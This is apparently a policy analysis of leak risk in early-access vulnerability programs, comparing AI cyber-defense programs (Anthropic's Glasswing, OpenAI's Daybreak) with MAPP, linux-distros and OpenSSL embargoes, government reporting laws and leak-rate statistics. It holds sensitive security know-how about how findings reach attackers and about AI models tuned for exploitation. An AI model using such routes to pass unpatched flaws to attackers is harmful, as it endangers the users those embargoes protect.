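In 2021 three Chinese authorities, the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), issued a regulation on software flaws. According to The Wire China, companies in the industry must report all flaws to MIIT within 48 hours of discovering them. The deadline applies even if there is no patch and no sign of an attack.

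It is unclear whether a company "discovers" a flaw when Microsoft tells it about one. If it does, the deadline affects the two MAPP tiers very differently. A partner with 24 hours' notice doesn't have to report the flaw until a day after the patch is public, while a partner with two weeks' notice has to report it 12 days before. Under the 30-day embargo that Anthropic will use for serious flaws from January 2027, a government could have a finding 28 days before publication.

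The main worry is China's foreign intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, rather than the ministry that collects the reports. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, has found that the intelligence service can access whatever companies report. In 2022 Microsoft noted that Chinese hackers had begun exploiting a larger number of previously unknown flaws immediately after the reporting duty took effect. That fits Cary's account, but Microsoft could count only the attacks it knew about, and the rise may have had other causes.

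Flaws can also reach the Chinese government through a channel that doesn't depend on the 2021 regulation. The Ministry of State Security runs a national vulnerability database, and 12 of the 19 Chinese MAPP partners are official "technical support units" for it. Ten of those are in the top tier, which obliges them to submit at least 20 flaws a year, three of them critical. The quota gives these companies a reason to submit what they have, including flaws they learn about from Microsoft, and their staff already know whom to contact. They could, however, meet the quota with their own research. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future concluded that the ministry probably passed serious flaws to its hacking teams and delayed publishing them.

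China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which FDD quotes, also requires companies more generally to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts." Information may pass through business ties without a government demand. Qi An Xin, the parent company of one MAPP partner, owns 13% of i-Soon, a hacking contractor. In leaked chat logs, i-Soon's executives discussed whether they could get details of a flaw from the Ministry of Public Security, which suggests that contractors saw the government as a source of such information.

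A confidentiality agreement does little to prevent legally required disclosure, because it can't release a company from its own country's law. A partner that receives a lawful demand has to break either the agreement or the law, and only breaking the law can put its managers in prison.

### Microsoft's response and the case for keeping Chinese partners

In July 2025, Microsoft restricted what MAPP shares with companies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments," which include China. It confirmed the change in August. Windows Central reports that these companies no longer receive proof-of-concept code (a working demonstration of an attack) and instead get a more general written description at the same time as the patch.

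The change in timing matters more than the missing code, because a partner that hears of a flaw on the day of the patch has no advance information to leak. These companies are still called MAPP partners, but in practice they are no longer in the early-access group.

Microsoft had reasons not to make this change years earlier. Cary describes the program as balancing the protection of Microsoft's users in China against the danger that someone there will use the information to attack. Hundreds of millions of people use security products from companies such as Tencent and Alibaba, and those products work better on patch day if their makers have had time to prepare. Adam Kozy, who runs the consultancy SinaCyber, told The Wire China that Chinese membership was still a good thing because it shows the US more of what China can do, though he thought Microsoft had overseen its partners poorly. Mei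 Danowski, who writes about China's security industry, thought NSFOCUS and Venustech, two old companies with large international businesses, were reasonable choices as long as they weren't on a sanctions list.

FDD argues for excluding Chinese firms, and wants other US technology companies to do the same in similar programs. Its argument is strongest against companies with a reporting duty, because they must report even if they mean well. The case for a general rule based on nationality is weaker, since there has been one proven breach by a Chinese company in 17 years.

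Microsoft's compromise seems sensible for a program with short notice periods. Chinese customers lose almost nothing if they install patches immediately. Those who patch late rely on their security product for longer, and its maker now has to begin work from a written description on the same day attackers start studying the patch.

### The EU's reporting duty

Microsoft's criterion, read literally, now also fits the European Union. Since September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain flaws to public authorities. Ruohonen and Timmers (2024) explain in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* that a manufacturer has 24 hours to send a first warning, 72 hours to add details and two weeks to deliver its final report. The reports go to both a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

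The deadline is shorter than China's, but the duty covers far fewer flaws.

| | China's 2021 regulation | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies in the industry | Manufacturers of the affected product |
| Which flaws | All that they discover | Only those that attackers are already exploiting |
| First deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | MIIT, with access for the Ministry of State Security according to Cary | A national CSIRT and ENISA, then usually other CSIRTs |

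The Act applies when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. Good-faith testing doesn't count, so a Glasswing member doesn't have to report a flaw that it finds in its own product and confirms by writing an exploit. A member that finds a flaw in someone else's product has no duty under this rule, although it may report voluntarily. The Act doesn't cover cars, medical devices, cloud services or non-commercial open-source projects.

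During the negotiations, some companies and member states feared that reports would spread sensitive information across Europe. A CSIRT normally has to pass a report through a shared platform to its counterparts wherever the product is available. For software sold online, Ruohonen and Timmers think this means all of its counterparts. CSIRTs also have to tell the relevant market surveillance authorities, which range from product safety offices to customs.

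A report shared with ENISA and one CSIRT in each of the 27 member states would have 28 holders. If each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the risk of a leak is 2.8%. Adding three market surveillance authorities per country makes 109 holders and raises the risk to 10%. These agencies are also attractive targets because they hold reports from many manufacturers. The platform they all share is another weak point.

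The EU's main concession to these critics was to let a CSIRT delay passing on a report. The manufacturer has to request the delay, and one of three conditions has to apply: no other member state is affected, immediate reporting would harm a member state's essential interests, or the reporting itself would create an imminent high security risk. The CSIRT still has to tell ENISA that it is delaying. Ruohonen and Timmers think the conditions are so loose that most reports could qualify. Delaying those reports would help secrecy, but each country's CSIRT makes the decision, and manufacturers can't know in advance what it will be.

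The restriction to exploited flaws probably protects users more than the delays do. At least one attacker already knows about any flaw that the Act covers, so a leak from an agency can't cause the first attack. A leak can still do damage, for example by revealing to ransomware gangs a flaw that one spy agency had been using sparingly.

An early-access program thus adds little to this flow of reports as long as its findings stay secret. If a finding leaks and someone exploits it, the manufacturer must start notifying the authorities within 24 hours, and dozens of agencies may know about the flaw before there is a patch.

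### The US order of June 2026

The US government has also decided which countries' citizens may use an early-access model. Its export-control directive of 12 June 2026 against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 applied to all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the directive without details of the security concern. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had to switch the models off for Americans as well.

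Early-access programs admit organizations, which employ people of many nationalities. A developer that might have to exclude a country at short notice therefore needs to know each user's citizenship in advance. Location is easier to check but doesn't establish citizenship. Around the time of the order, JPMorgan Chase cut off its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models, according to Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. A rule like that would block an American in Hong Kong and admit a Chinese citizen in New York.

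The directive did not cover older models, including the original Mythos Preview. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that they could still use it (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). The order therefore did little to prevent foreign use of such tools. When Anthropic tested the behavior that had prompted the order, every other model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also demonstrate the one exploit that Fable 5 had demonstrated. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the US Commerce Department's AI testing center agreed that the safeguards on Fable 5 were extremely strong.

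ENISA probably did not yet have access when the order came, although several reports named it among the users that lost access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June, less than two weeks before the order, that the agency was going to be the first EU body to join Glasswing. An ENISA official said at about that time that it had no active access yet, and the EU still had to set up a secure arrangement for using the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

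When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, only some US organizations had regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only around September, and it did not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1, which existed by then. The UK's AI Security Institute reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 either, although it had been among the first organizations outside the US to test the original model.

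The formal ban lasted 18 days, so it can't account for the whole three-month delay. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also attributes part of the delay to long negotiations over what ENISA would be allowed to do. The European Commission is planning a more regular procedure for such access, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

Foreign recipients have their own reasons to worry about government access. After the order, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious misuse and of ways around its safeguards, and participation in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. These commitments can help defenders, and they include no promise to hand over partners' findings. But a European utility may still ask what happens to its list of unpatched flaws, much as a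 US company would if its supplier were Chinese.

### The cost of excluding a country

Suppose that 40 of 200 recipients are in one country and the window is half a year. In one case, their government has no way of getting findings to attackers, and in the other, there is a 30% chance that it will pass findings to them. The table compares keeping the 40 recipients with excluding them, at the two leak rates from the illustrative pool.

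| Leak rate (λ) | Government route (g) | Risk with all 200 | Risk without the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | None | 18% | 15% |
| 0.002 | 30% | 43% | 15% |
| 0.02 | None | 86% | 80% |
| 0.02 | 30% | 91% | 80% |

Exclusion always removes a fifth of the defenders, but it greatly reduces the risk only in the second row, where the government is a real danger and the other recipients are careful. If recipients leak often, an attacker will probably get the finding from one of the other 160 anyway.

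Excluding a country also leaves other countries less protected. If a hospital in India finds a flaw in a widely used open-source library, the patch protects hospitals everywhere, but if the hospital has no early access, the flaw may remain until an attacker finds it. The loss is greatest for software that only the excluded country uses, such as its tax system or its power companies' control programs, because no recipient elsewhere is likely to check it.

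Delay can do nearly as much harm as exclusion. ENISA waited three months, which is between a quarter and a half of the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected its head start to last.

A developer can often give a recipient partial access. It can let recipients in a country with a broad reporting law scan their own code but withhold findings about software that other countries use. The scans would then expose mainly the recipients' own flaws to their own government. For shared findings, the developer can send a description with the patch, as Microsoft now does. These limits work less well for hosted access because, as with compartments, recipients can use their accounts to scan software that isn't theirs.

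## What past early-notice programs show

Although software makers have warned chosen organizations about flaws for decades, few programs publish enough to replace the invented leak rates in the earlier examples with measured ones. A useful record has to include the notices that stayed secret as well as those disclosed early, and give a cause for each early disclosure. For Microsoft's MAPP, outsiders know of one confirmed leak and two suspected ones, but they have no complete record of the notices that stayed secret.

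The table compares eight programs and cases. The first, linux-distros, is a private mailing list for organizations that maintain versions of the Linux operating system. OpenSSL is an encryption library that much of the internet relies on.

| Program or case | Pool | Window | Material shared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linux-distros and its sister list | 25 operating-system teams in 2025 | Up to 14 days | Flaw details, often patches, sometimes exploits | 6 of 274 secrets out early since 2024, with no confirmed leak by a member |
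| OpenSSL prenotification | Those teams, related projects and some paying customers | Usually two weeks | Details and patches | All eight notices to the lists since 2024 ended on the planned day |
| DNS flaw, 2008 | 16 people at first, later many vendors | 14 weeks until the patch | A design flaw in the internet's address system | Patch on time, but details out 16 days early |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | A few companies | About a week | A flaw in OpenSSL and its patch | Published two days early, after a second team found it |
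| Spectre and Meltdown, 2018 | Chipmakers, system developers and large cloud companies | Seven months | Processor flaws and fixes | Published six days early, after outsiders studied public patches |
| Android's advance patches | Device makers and chip suppliers | At least a month | Patches | No public count of leaks |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers, number unknown | One week | Model weights | Someone posted the weights online |
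| Mistral, 2024 | Early customers, number unknown | Unknown | Model weights | A customer's employee posted a copy |

### Famous secrets and why they mislead

The DNS flaw let an attacker send people to a fake website even if they had typed the right address. Dan Kaminsky, the researcher who found it, brought 16 people together at Microsoft in March 2008, and vendors released patches on 8 July. The group had chosen a fix that did not show exactly where the flaw was, and Kaminsky planned to explain it at a conference on 6 August. On 21 July another researcher published a good guess at what the flaw was. The vendors had kept the secret for over three months, but Matasano, a security firm that Kaminsky had briefed even though it had no patch to write, then posted a full explanation by mistake. Attack code followed within days.

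OpenSSL disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory, earlier than planned even though it had not leaked. Google reported the flaw to OpenSSL on 1 April 2014, and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently within days. OpenSSL had planned to publish on 9 April but did so on the 7th when it heard about the second discovery, because a flaw that two teams had found might already be known to a third.

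Outsiders learned of Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let programs read data processors should have kept from them, through the work to fix them. Google told the chipmakers in June 2017, and the companies involved agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Linux developers work in public, and in December people noticed them rushing through a large and oddly explained change. An AMD engineer's comment on why his company's chips did not need the change was another hint. By 3 January outsiders had worked out enough that the companies published early.

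Android's program is closer in scale to a broad AI program, because Google has to give patches to many manufacturers before it publishes a monthly bulletin. In 2025 the developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, said that these patches leak widely, including to attackers. There is no public count of these leaks, so the claim is hard to check.

The two AI cases involve leaked model weights, which Glasswing recipients never receive. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave it to researchers who applied. A week later, a download link appeared on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, a model that resembled Mistral's work appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. We can't calculate a leak rate from either case because the number of recipients is unknown.

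All five one-off cases in the table ended with a leak or an early disclosure, but they have the same selection bias as Grimes's three exposed secrets. In June 2024 the linux-distros members learned of a flaw that could let an outsider take over servers through OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to them remotely. They had 11 days' notice, and the news came out on the planned date. Hardly anyone discusses that embargo, even though the flaw became famous.

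### The linux-distros list

A Linux distribution is a complete operating system built around the Linux kernel, its core program. When someone finds a flaw in a component that Debian, Red Hat and Ubuntu share, all three need to ship the same fix. They learn of such flaws before they become public through private lists run by Openwall, a security project. In 2025, Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* named 21 members of linux-distros, including teams at Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Four more teams, including those behind FreeBSD and NetBSD, belonged only to the sister list, distros, which reaches all 25.

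To join the list, a distribution needs users outside its own organization and at least a year's record of releasing security fixes within 10 days of publication, because a slow team would gain little from a few days' notice. Someone already on the list, or a long-standing participant in Openwall's public list, has to vouch for one of the applicants. The discussion of each application is public. Openwall subscribes named individuals, not group addresses, so a company can't add a whole department with one subscription. The server encrypts each message separately to each subscriber's key.

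The embargo can last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers less than seven. During that time, members may tell only the people on their own team who need to know to prepare the fix, not the rest of their company or their customers. They can't ship the fix during the embargo even if they don't explain it, because others could find the flaw by studying the change. A member that leaks must report the leak at once, investigate it, and explain how it will prevent another.

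This is close to the design that follows from the earlier models: few recipients, few people in each, little onward sharing and a short window. It is also one of the few programs with a nearly complete public record. Openwall (2026) gives the planned and actual publication dates of every report from January to October, and similar tables cover earlier years. The tables don't label leaks, so the last column below counts reports that became public clearly before their planned date, leaving out differences of a few hours.

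| Period | Reports | Mean embargo (days) | Median embargo (days) | Public early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 57 | 6.95 | 7.41 | 0 |
| 2025 | 79 | 6.95 | 6.99 | 1 |
| January–October 2026 | 139 | 8.62 | 6.73 | 5 |

One of the 2024 reports was already public when it reached the list, so there were 274 embargoes in total. The list is getting much busier. It received 67 reports in the first ten months of 2025 and more than twice as many in the same months of 2026.

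The median window shortened slightly in 2026, so the higher mean doesn't show that the usual window got longer. The mean rose because seven reports stayed on the private list for 26 to 58 days, far beyond the limit. Without them, it would be 6.95 days, the same as in both earlier years. The longest-held report was described as "AI slop" when it was eventually posted publicly. In at least two of the seven cases, the flaw had become public elsewhere weeks before anyone posted it to Openwall's public list, so the figures overstate how long those flaws stayed secret.

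OpenSSL uses the same members as the core of its own program. In 2020 it gave advance notice only of flaws in its two most serious categories, at most seven days ahead. In its *Security Policy Update on prenotifications*, OpenSSL then added customers who pay for premium support, while acknowledging that telling more people raises the chance of a leak. According to OpenSSL's *Security Policy*, notice now usually comes two weeks ahead and covers moderate flaws as well. OpenSSL can drop organizations that leak or that add no value over time.

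Its eight notices to the lists since 2024 each lasted about 14 days and ended on the planned date. Although this is a very small sample, the result is encouraging.

### Six early disclosures

Only a leak by a member counts against the list's leak rate. The six early disclosures had several causes.

| Flaw | List told | Planned date | Public | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| systemd, a Linux system manager | 23 December 2025 | 6 January (first 15 January) | 28 December | Unknown |
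| Dirty Frag, in the Linux kernel | 7 May 2026 | 12 May | 7 May | An outsider read the public fix |
| A process-permission check in the Linux kernel | 14 May | 20 May | 15 May | An outsider published exploits after the public fix |
| uutils, a set of basic commands | 19 August | 26 August | 20 August | The flaw was already public on the project's issue tracker |
| PHP, a language for websites | 19 October | 22 October | 21 October | Someone who knew told an outsider |
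| eMudhra, a certificate issuer | 19 October | 2 November | 20 October | Unknown |

None of the six cases is a confirmed leak by a list member. Three had causes that would have had the same effect if the list had only one member. Members might have been involved in the other three, but in the PHP case the developers had also told people outside the list, and the tables give no explanation for the systemd and eMudhra cases.

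Of the six flaws disclosed early, five were public within two days of the notice and the sixth within five days, so cutting the maximum embargo from 14 days to seven would not have prevented any of these disclosures. A shorter embargo still limits the harm from a slow or quiet leak, which would not appear in these tables. The timing of the six disclosures is evidence against the basic model's assumption that risk builds up evenly over time.

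### Dirty Frag

Dirty Frag is the clearest example of why timing alone doesn't prove a leak. It combined two kernel flaws that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported them to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April 2026 and submitted patches to a public development list, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). On 7 May at 15:01 UTC, he sent the details and an exploit to the linux-distros mailing list, with a five-day embargo. Someone else published an exploit for one of the flaws that same day. Kim consulted the distributions and made everything public at 18:59, about four hours after the embargo began.

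The Record's *dirty frag linux kernel hit by second major bug* reported that nobody knew who the third party was, but a developer who goes by _SiCk later came forward. SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, explained that the exploit came from a fix in the kernel's public code rather than from a leak by a list member. Another security researcher, Brad Spengler, had publicly pointed out that the fix resembled one for a recent serious flaw called Copy Fail. _SiCk read this, saw how to use the flaw, and wrote the exploit without contact with anyone under the embargo or knowledge of its date.

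This is the developer's own account, and it covers one exploit, not everything that was circulating. But anyone can check that the fix was public, and the message credits the people whose work led to the discovery. A leak would also have had to happen very quickly. If each of 25 members leaked at a rate of 0.02 a year, the chance of any leak in a given four hours would be about 1 in 4,400.

The list's rules partly explain the timing. They require anyone reporting a kernel flaw to tell the kernel's security team first and wait for the fix. Since kernel fixes appear in public, list members tend to learn of a flaw at about the time outsiders can start to study it. Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is, but it has made exceptions for kernel flaws when the fix didn't look security-related. These exceptions depend on no outsider recognizing that the fix closes a security flaw,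 and people are getting better at recognizing such fixes.

It happened again a week later. Qualys' *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function* (2026) reports that on 14 May kernel developers fixed the flaw in public, Spengler published a short analysis, and _SiCk released two exploits. When Qualys, the security company that had reported the flaw, contacted linux-distros that evening, members told it to go to the public list instead. A table that recorded only dates would make it look as if both embargoes had broken within hours of members hearing the secret.

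_SiCk found the flaw behind Dirty Frag without AI, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, and told the outlet, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into". The same article reports that Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation was tempted to give up on embargoes for any flaw found with a language model, since someone else could easily find it the same way. The developer Greg Dahlman replied that dropping embargoes would not solve the underlying problem, which is that AI has made flaws much easier to find but patching has not sped up to match. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, agreed. He also confirmed that different groups now report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

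With a large early-access pool, some early disclosures will therefore look like leaks when they are not. A developer that removed recipients after each of these would lose defenders without preventing any leaks. The SharePoint attacks may not have come from a leak either, although they began before any patch was public.

### The PHP leak

The PHP case is different, because someone with advance knowledge almost certainly passed it on. PHP runs a large share of the world's websites, and two flaws in it could let an outsider run code on a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the history. PHP's developers had noticed signs of one problem in 2024 but knew no way to exploit it. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The security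 company Wiz found another way to attack it by 24 August.

The flaws then stayed secret for ten weeks. The developers notified the linux-distros mailing list on 19 October at 16:02 UTC, three days before the planned release. About 23 hours later, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online.

Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the first public mention to a post on the forum Hacker News that cited a "reliable source". The security firm watchTowr then confirmed the flaws were real. The forum user had not known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Either a recipient or someone a recipient had told passed the information on.

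The timing suggests that the leak may have come through linux-distros. If the same people had known throughout the ten weeks and the risk had been constant, the chance of a leak falling in the last 23 hours would be only 1.4%. But watchTowr, which is a security firm and not a distribution, was also under the embargo, as its statement shows. The planned release time was 14:00 UTC on the list, 15:00 by implication in watchTowr's statement and 16:00 in the forum post, so the forum user's source may not have been working from the list's notice. The safest conclusion is that the risk rose sharply as the release approached and more people heard, through whichever channel.

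A second breach was deliberate. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports that the foundation accused Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, of breaking the embargo. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks justified shipping the fixes before the embargo ended. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up and that shipping early was the wrong decision. Either way, Chainguard acted on its own judgment of what was best for users, as in the unilateralist's curse. Neither Chainguard nor watchTowr was on the list in 2025.

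After a leak, PHP's developers moved the release forward by a day. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, so the leak was disruptive even though it shortened the early-notice window by only a day.

There may also have been an earlier, less visible leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches. That was about two days before members of the linux-distros list learned of them, so the list can't have been the source. The attacker may have found the flaw independently, as Calif and OpenAI did, or learned of it from someone who had known since August.

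### Estimating a rate from few leaks or none

Suppose no member of linux-distros leaked in 2026. As with the illustrative pool's half-year without a leak, that doesn't make the leak rate zero. If each report has a probability p of leaking through a member, the usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record over n reports would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 139 reports and no leaks, the upper bound is about 2.2% per report. With OpenSSL's eight notices, the rule gives 38%. The approximation is poor for so few trials, but the exact bound of 31% is still too high to be very reassuring.

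If people notice only a fraction d of leaks, a record with no known leaks is weaker evidence, and the upper bound becomes about 3/(n × d). With one known leak, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. The table applies this to the 139 reports, counting one leak if a list member was responsible for the PHP disclosure and two if a member was also responsible for the eMudhra disclosure.

| Leaks by members in 139 reports | Upper bound if people notice every leak | If they notice half | If they notice a tenth |
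|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 4.3% | 22% |
| 1 (PHP) | 3.4% | 6.8% | 34% |
| 2 (PHP and eMudhra) | 4.5% | 9.1% | 45% |

The bound depends more on the fraction of leaks that were noticed than on how the doubtful cases are classified. Counting two more cases as leaks roughly doubles the bound, while missing nine leaks in ten multiplies it by ten.

Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 reports leak would take about 3,000 reports without a leak, or 18 years at the list's 2026 pace.

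The record can still rule out some leak rates. CERT/CC's illustration gave each party a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking per case. At that rate, the 25 members should have produced about seven leaks over the 274 embargoes since January 2024, and the chance of none would be 0.1%. The members therefore seem to leak less often than CERT/CC's example assumed, at least in ways that people notice. This conclusion is weaker if members caused all three disclosures that might have come from them, because the chance of three or fewer leaks at CERT/CC's rate would be 9%.

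A good record in a small, fast program is limited evidence about a large, slow one. Multiplying the time each report spent under embargo on linux-distros by the list's 25 members gives about 146 recipient-years of holding one finding. With no leaks, the upper bound on λ is 3/146, or 0.02 a year, the same as the higher of the two rates used for the illustrative pool. At that rate, the risk of a leak is 1% when 25 members hold a finding for a week and 64% when 200 recipients hold one for 90 days. The true rate may be far lower, but nearly three years without a confirmed leak on linux-distros doesn't prove that a developer's broader program is safe.

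### Leaks that nobody notices

Public leaks are much more likely to be noticed than secret ones. A post on Hacker News is hard to miss, and some Openwall members are assigned to watch public channels for secrets that come out early. In 2025, Amazon had this job, with SUSE as its backup. But if a member's employee sold a finding to one careful buyer, the embargo would still end on the planned date and be listed in the table as a success. The 2.2% bound is therefore reasonable for public leaks but provides almost no information about secret ones.

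A count of early publications would miss the leak from vendor-sec, the mailing list that distributions used to coordinate before linux-distros. In 2011 its administrator discovered that someone had broken into the server, probably to read the messages, and could not tell how long the intruder had been there. The list shut down soon afterwards. The break-in may have exposed every secret that passed through the server while the intruder had access.

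The break-in also shows a weakness of the rule of three, which assumes that each report is an independent trial. A leak through a mail server or a member's mailbox can expose dozens of reports at once. The 139 reports of 2026 may be closer to one test of the server and 25 tests of the members than to 139 independent tests. Encrypting messages to individual members protects them in transit, but the server still has to decrypt each one before re-encrypting it.

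Even problems in the list's own records went unnoticed for a while. Gentoo and later Amazon had compiled the list's statistics, but eventually nobody did. When Openwall's founder caught up on 2023, he found that several of the 86 reports so far that year had stayed private far beyond the limit (Solar Designer, 2023, *announcing sponsorship; distros list statistics for 2023*). These were delays rather than leaks, and every member could read the archive that showed them. Openwall has since tracked reports as they come in, yet several in 2026 still overran the limit by weeks.

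Unlike the operators of a mailing list, an AI developer can log what each account does with a hosted model. It could also give recipients slightly different versions of a document, or plant a fake finding that no outsider should know, so that a leak would point to its source. Mensch said the leaked Mistral copy carried a watermark. These measures raise d, the fraction of leaks noticed, without changing the number of leaks. If d rose from a tenth to a half, the same clean record would support an upper bound five times lower.

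## Choosing between a small group and a broad program

A developer can't work out the right pool size from past programs, because they leave the leak rate uncertain by at least a factor of ten. Organizations with dangerous findings or tools have still had to choose, and their choices differ. Anthropic began with a small vetted group, OpenAI admits thousands of defenders after checking who they are, and the Linux kernel's security team gives nobody advance notice.

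### The case for a small group

A small early-access group can protect many more people than its own members. Anthropic looked for organizations whose code many others depend on, and it estimated in June that a major attack on most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people. When one of these organizations fixes a flaw, every customer that installs the update benefits without having been told anything secret.

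A developer that starts with a small group can also add recipients later, whereas one that admits a recipient too early can't take back the findings it has shared.

Notifying recipients also takes time. OpenSSL's *Early access to security issues for support customers?*, published before the project opened its notices to paying customers, explains that notifying a few operating-system makers could take several days of work per release. The effort was worthwhile because those companies tested the patches and found mistakes that would otherwise have forced several releases in quick succession. Companies that only use the library would have needed vetting and confidentiality agreements, and probably wouldn't have found as many mistakes.

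The US government wanted Glasswing to stay small, at least for a while. In late April 2026 Anthropic planned to add about 70 organizations to the original 50. Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, cite an unnamed official who confirmed that the administration opposed the plan. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the opposition to concerns about security and computing capacity. Officials including David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, thought that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The National Security Agency was already using the model, so these officials may have worried that adding users would leave less capacity for the government. Anthropic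 replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

Only the security objection concerns leaks, and neither objection prevented an expansion for long. About five weeks later, Anthropic announced 150 new members, more than twice as many as the White House had opposed adding, after what it described as several weeks of collaboration with the government and others. It is unclear whether the officials changed their minds, or why.

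### The case for a broad program

A week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI announced it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. About 40 organizations were getting Mythos Preview at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company prefers objective tests, such as identity checks, that it can increasingly automate.

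The current program, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Both are open to approved individuals and organizations, as OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Models | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual cybersecurity filters | Specialized models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Intended work | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analyzing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Advanced vulnerability research, testing exploits, authorized attacks |
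| Share of advanced attack requests the model completes in OpenAI's test | 2.0% | 95.0% |

By 3 September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The company also committed $1 billion, mostly for use within six months, to subsidize access, training and support for defenders with small budgets, such as water systems, community banks and local governments. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reported that NATO's core institutions also had access.

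The best argument for a broad program is that a small group leaves out people who have no other way to get a comparable model. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only these people. A spy agency may steal a model, buy access through a reseller or use a foreign one, while a water utility probably can't do any of these. In Commey's illustrative case, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and ordinary defenders take 1.43. These values are assumed, but if attackers really are faster, a restriction delays the utility longer than it delays the spy agency.

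A program with 2,000 recipients would have four leaks a year at a leak rate of 0.002 per recipient per year, and 40 at a rate of 0.02. Such a program therefore makes sense only if a typical leak does little harm. Blue's 2% completion rate is encouraging because it is close to the 1.5% rate for ordinary users making the same requests of the same model. Someone who stole a Blue account would gain little help with advanced attacks, though they could still use it to look for flaws. OpenAI also monitors use and has required hardware security keys on individual accounts since September.

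The two companies differ less in practice than in their arguments, since both share weaker capabilities widely and keep the strongest ones for fewer people. Days before it introduced the Blue and Red tiers, OpenAI delayed a model called Astra because safety tests found critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber below that critical level but still let a group of trusted customers try it first. Anthropic now accepts individuals in its lowest tier.

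### The case for telling nobody early

Copy Fail, the Linux kernel flaw that preceded Dirty Frag, became public at the end of April 2026 along with an easy-to-use exploit. The kernel already had a fix, but distributions had not realized how urgent it was. Openwall's founder asked the kernel's security team to warn the linux-distros list about a week before such disclosures. He noted that the team had published a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 for Copy Fail, but had scored 167 other flaws the same day, some as high as 9.8.

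In *CVE-2026-31431* (Greg KH, 2026), Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that the team may not notify anyone ahead of time, because otherwise "we will have to tell everyone about everything". He described this as the only policy that legal and government agencies would accept. He advises users to install the latest kernel release, which contains every known fix.

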